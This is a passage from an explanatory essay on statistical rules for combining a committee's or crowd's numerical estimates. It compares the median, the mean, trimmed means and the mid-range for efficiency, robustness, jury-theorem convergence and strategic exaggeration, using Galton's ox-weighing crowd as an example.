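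The mid-range has this advantage only when there is a sharp limit to how wrong anyone can be. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Adaptive Location Estimation via Multiscale Mid-Summaries*, note that with normal errors the mid-range's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n). A group of 100 would have to grow to roughly 100 million to halve that error. With Laplace errors, the mid-range's error does not shrink to zero however large the group becomes.

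A committee is usually much smaller than these results assume. For five members, the table gives each rule's variance as a multiple of the mean's:

| Errors | Median | Olympic mean | Mean | Mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.07 |
| Normal | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Uniform | 2.14 | 1.51 | 1 | 0.71 |

The Olympic mean, which discards the highest and lowest answers, has a lower variance than the median in every row, even for Laplace errors, where the median is the maximum-likelihood estimate. A maximum-likelihood estimate can be relied on to have the smallest variance only in large samples, although *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) treats it as the estimate with the smallest variance. With normal errors, even the mid-range has a lower variance than the median in a group of five.

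### Letting the answers choose the rule

A group that doesn't know how its errors are distributed could try to learn this from the answers. Wang and Gao describe an earlier method that picks p from the data. Their own method averages several midpoints, each halfway between the k-th lowest and the k-th highest answer. It gives more weight to midpoints from parts of the list where the answers lie close together. For a wide class of symmetric error distributions, including the three above, its error is within a constant factor of the best achievable by someone who knew the distribution. The result does not specify the constant, so it is little help to a committee of five.

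Pearson had already written in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that the midpoint of almost any pair of symmetrical percentiles gives a better estimate than the median. For the ox, the midpoint of the quartiles is 1,199 pounds, only 2 pounds too high. But the midpoint of the 5th and 95th percentiles is 1,183.5 pounds, which is further off than the median. If errors were symmetric, all these midpoints would estimate the same weight, so the differences between them suggest that the method's main assumption, symmetry, fails for this crowd.

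### Protection against gross errors

One of the freelancers may have misplaced a decimal point. An estimator's breakdown point measures how many such mistakes it can withstand. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, define it as the largest share of the answers that could be replaced with any numbers at all while the estimate stays within fixed bounds. The median of n answers has a breakdown point of ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

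| Rule | Bad answers tolerated out of 5 | Bad answers tolerated out of 101 | Breakdown point in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Mean without the top and bottom quarters | 1 | 25 | 1/4 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-range | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some authors instead count the smallest number of bad answers that can ruin the estimate, which is always one more than the number it can withstand. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* therefore gives the mean a breakdown point of 1/n, and a trimmed mean that discards k answers at each end a breakdown point of (k + 1)/n. *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* notes that order statistics other than the median are less robust. For example, the second-lowest of five answers withstands one absurdly low answer but not two.

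A scale from 0 to 100 limits how far a mistake can move the outcome, but one wrong answer out of five can still move the mean by up to 20 points and the mid-range by up to 50.

The median can be the better choice even when gross errors are rare. Suppose the freelancers' ordinary errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, but occasionally one of them makes a slip that puts their answer 50 points too high. If this happens in more than about 2 percent of decisions, the median has a smaller average squared error than the mean.

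### When larger groups get closer to the truth

Dietrich and List call a member competent if the member has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value, and also a better than even chance of not underestimating it. They prove that if members are competent, equally reliable and independent of one another given the true value, the probability that the median is exactly right never falls as the group grows through odd sizes, and it approaches 1. The result does not assume any particular error distribution.

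The median is too high only if more than half of the members overestimate. Each member has a less than one-half probability of overestimating, so in a large group fewer than half will almost certainly do so. The same goes for underestimates. If each member has a 40 percent chance of overestimating, a 40 percent chance of underestimating and a 20 percent chance of being right, the median is right 37 percent of the time with five members, 69 percent with 25 and 96 percent with 101.

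This theorem generalises Condorcet's jury theorem, which is the same result for majority votes on yes/no questions, and extends a result about grades that Morreau proved in *Democracy without Enlightenment* (2020). It also means that when a group estimates several linked numbers, the risk of contradictory medians disappears as the group grows, because the true values are consistent with each other.

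Competence is hard to achieve on a fine scale. A member's chances of guessing at least the true value and at most the true value add up to 1 plus the chance of being exactly right. Both can exceed one half only if exact answers are possible, and when exact answers are rare, high and low errors must be almost equally common. Only one competitor guessed the ox's weight to the pound, and 55 percent guessed too high, so the crowd was not competent when measured in pounds. A larger crowd of the same kind would probably also have had a median near 1,208. The crowd was competent at choosing the right 50-pound band, however, and its median fell in that band. Galton's percentiles put about 35 percent of the guesses between 1,175 and 1,225, 30 percent below and 35 percent above.

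In a large group of independent members, the mean approaches the truth if the members' errors average zero, regardless of how many fall on each side. The ox crowd came very close to meeting this condition but did not meet the median's.

### Correcting for errors that lean one way

If members tend to overestimate, a group can use a lower order statistic instead of the median. In *A skewed jury theorem*, Kilinc (2025) proves a jury theorem for such rules that does not require competent members. Dietrich and List explain that the theorem requires only that a member's chances of not overestimating and of not underestimating add up to more than 1, which is true whenever the member has some chance of being exactly right.

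Suppose each member has a 25 percent chance of being too low, a 15 percent chance of being right and a 60 percent chance of being too high. In a large group, the correct answers will fall about 25 to 40 percent of the way up the sorted list. Taking the answer 30 percent of the way up will almost certainly give the true value, while the median will almost certainly be too high. With five members, the 30 percent rule picks the second-lowest answer. Like every order statistic, it is strategyproof.

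The group has to know the size of the bias in advance. Galton's table puts the ox's true weight at the 45th percentile, but nobody could have known that before the butcher weighed the carcass. A panel that makes the same kind of forecast every year can learn its bias from past results if the bias is stable. It could also keep using the mean and subtract its average past error.

### What shared evidence does

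Independence is often an unrealistic assumption. If all five freelancers base their estimates on the same outdated accounts, they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Dietrich and List treat such common influences as part of the situation and let competence vary between situations. Members only need to tend towards competence, which means that, for every ε > 0, their probability of not overestimating is at least as likely to be 1/2 + ε as 1/2 − ε. The same must hold for not underestimating. The median still becomes more accurate as the group grows, but its accuracy stays below 1 unless members are competent in every situation.

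For example, suppose the accounts are reliable four times out of five, and that when they are, members have the 40, 40 and 20 percent chances described earlier. Otherwise the accounts are misleading, and each member has a 60 percent chance of being too high, 20 percent of being too low and 20 percent of being right. The median is then right 34 percent of the time with five members and 77 percent with 101, but adding members can never raise this above 80 percent.

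The mean has the same limitation. If the errors of every two members have a correlation of 0.2, the mean of even a very large group has about the same variance as the mean of five independent members. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable rule still converges to the right answer if the average covariance between members becomes small as the group grows. This can happen if each member shares sources with only a few others, but not if everybody relies on the same report. For a small panel, one member with separate evidence may therefore help more than a better choice of p.

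### Experts who want their own estimate to prevail

The competitors in Plymouth could win a prize only by guessing accurately, so they had no reason to try to move the group's figure. But as Dietrich and List point out, an expert who wants a panel's answer to be close to their own estimate has a motive to exaggerate when the panel takes the mean, just as a member with a preferred value does.

If everyone does this, the mean loses its statistical justification. Suppose Galton's competitors had all wanted the crowd's mean to match their own guess. In equilibrium, the mean of their submitted answers would equal the uniform-phantom median of their true guesses. For the same true weight, that would be about 1,156 pounds if the permitted answers ran from 0 to 1,500, and about 1,218 if they ran from 0 to 3,000.

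The median removes this motive to exaggerate. Dietrich and List add that some experts would not exaggerate even under the mean, because they care about being truthful or know too little about their colleagues' estimates.

The median's protection also limits members who deserve more influence. If the freelancer who answered 40 is the only one who has read the accounts, the best estimate may be close to 40. That member could raise the mean from 20 to 32 by reporting 100, but the median would stay at 14 for any report above 14. To raise it, they would have to show the others the accounts before the vote.
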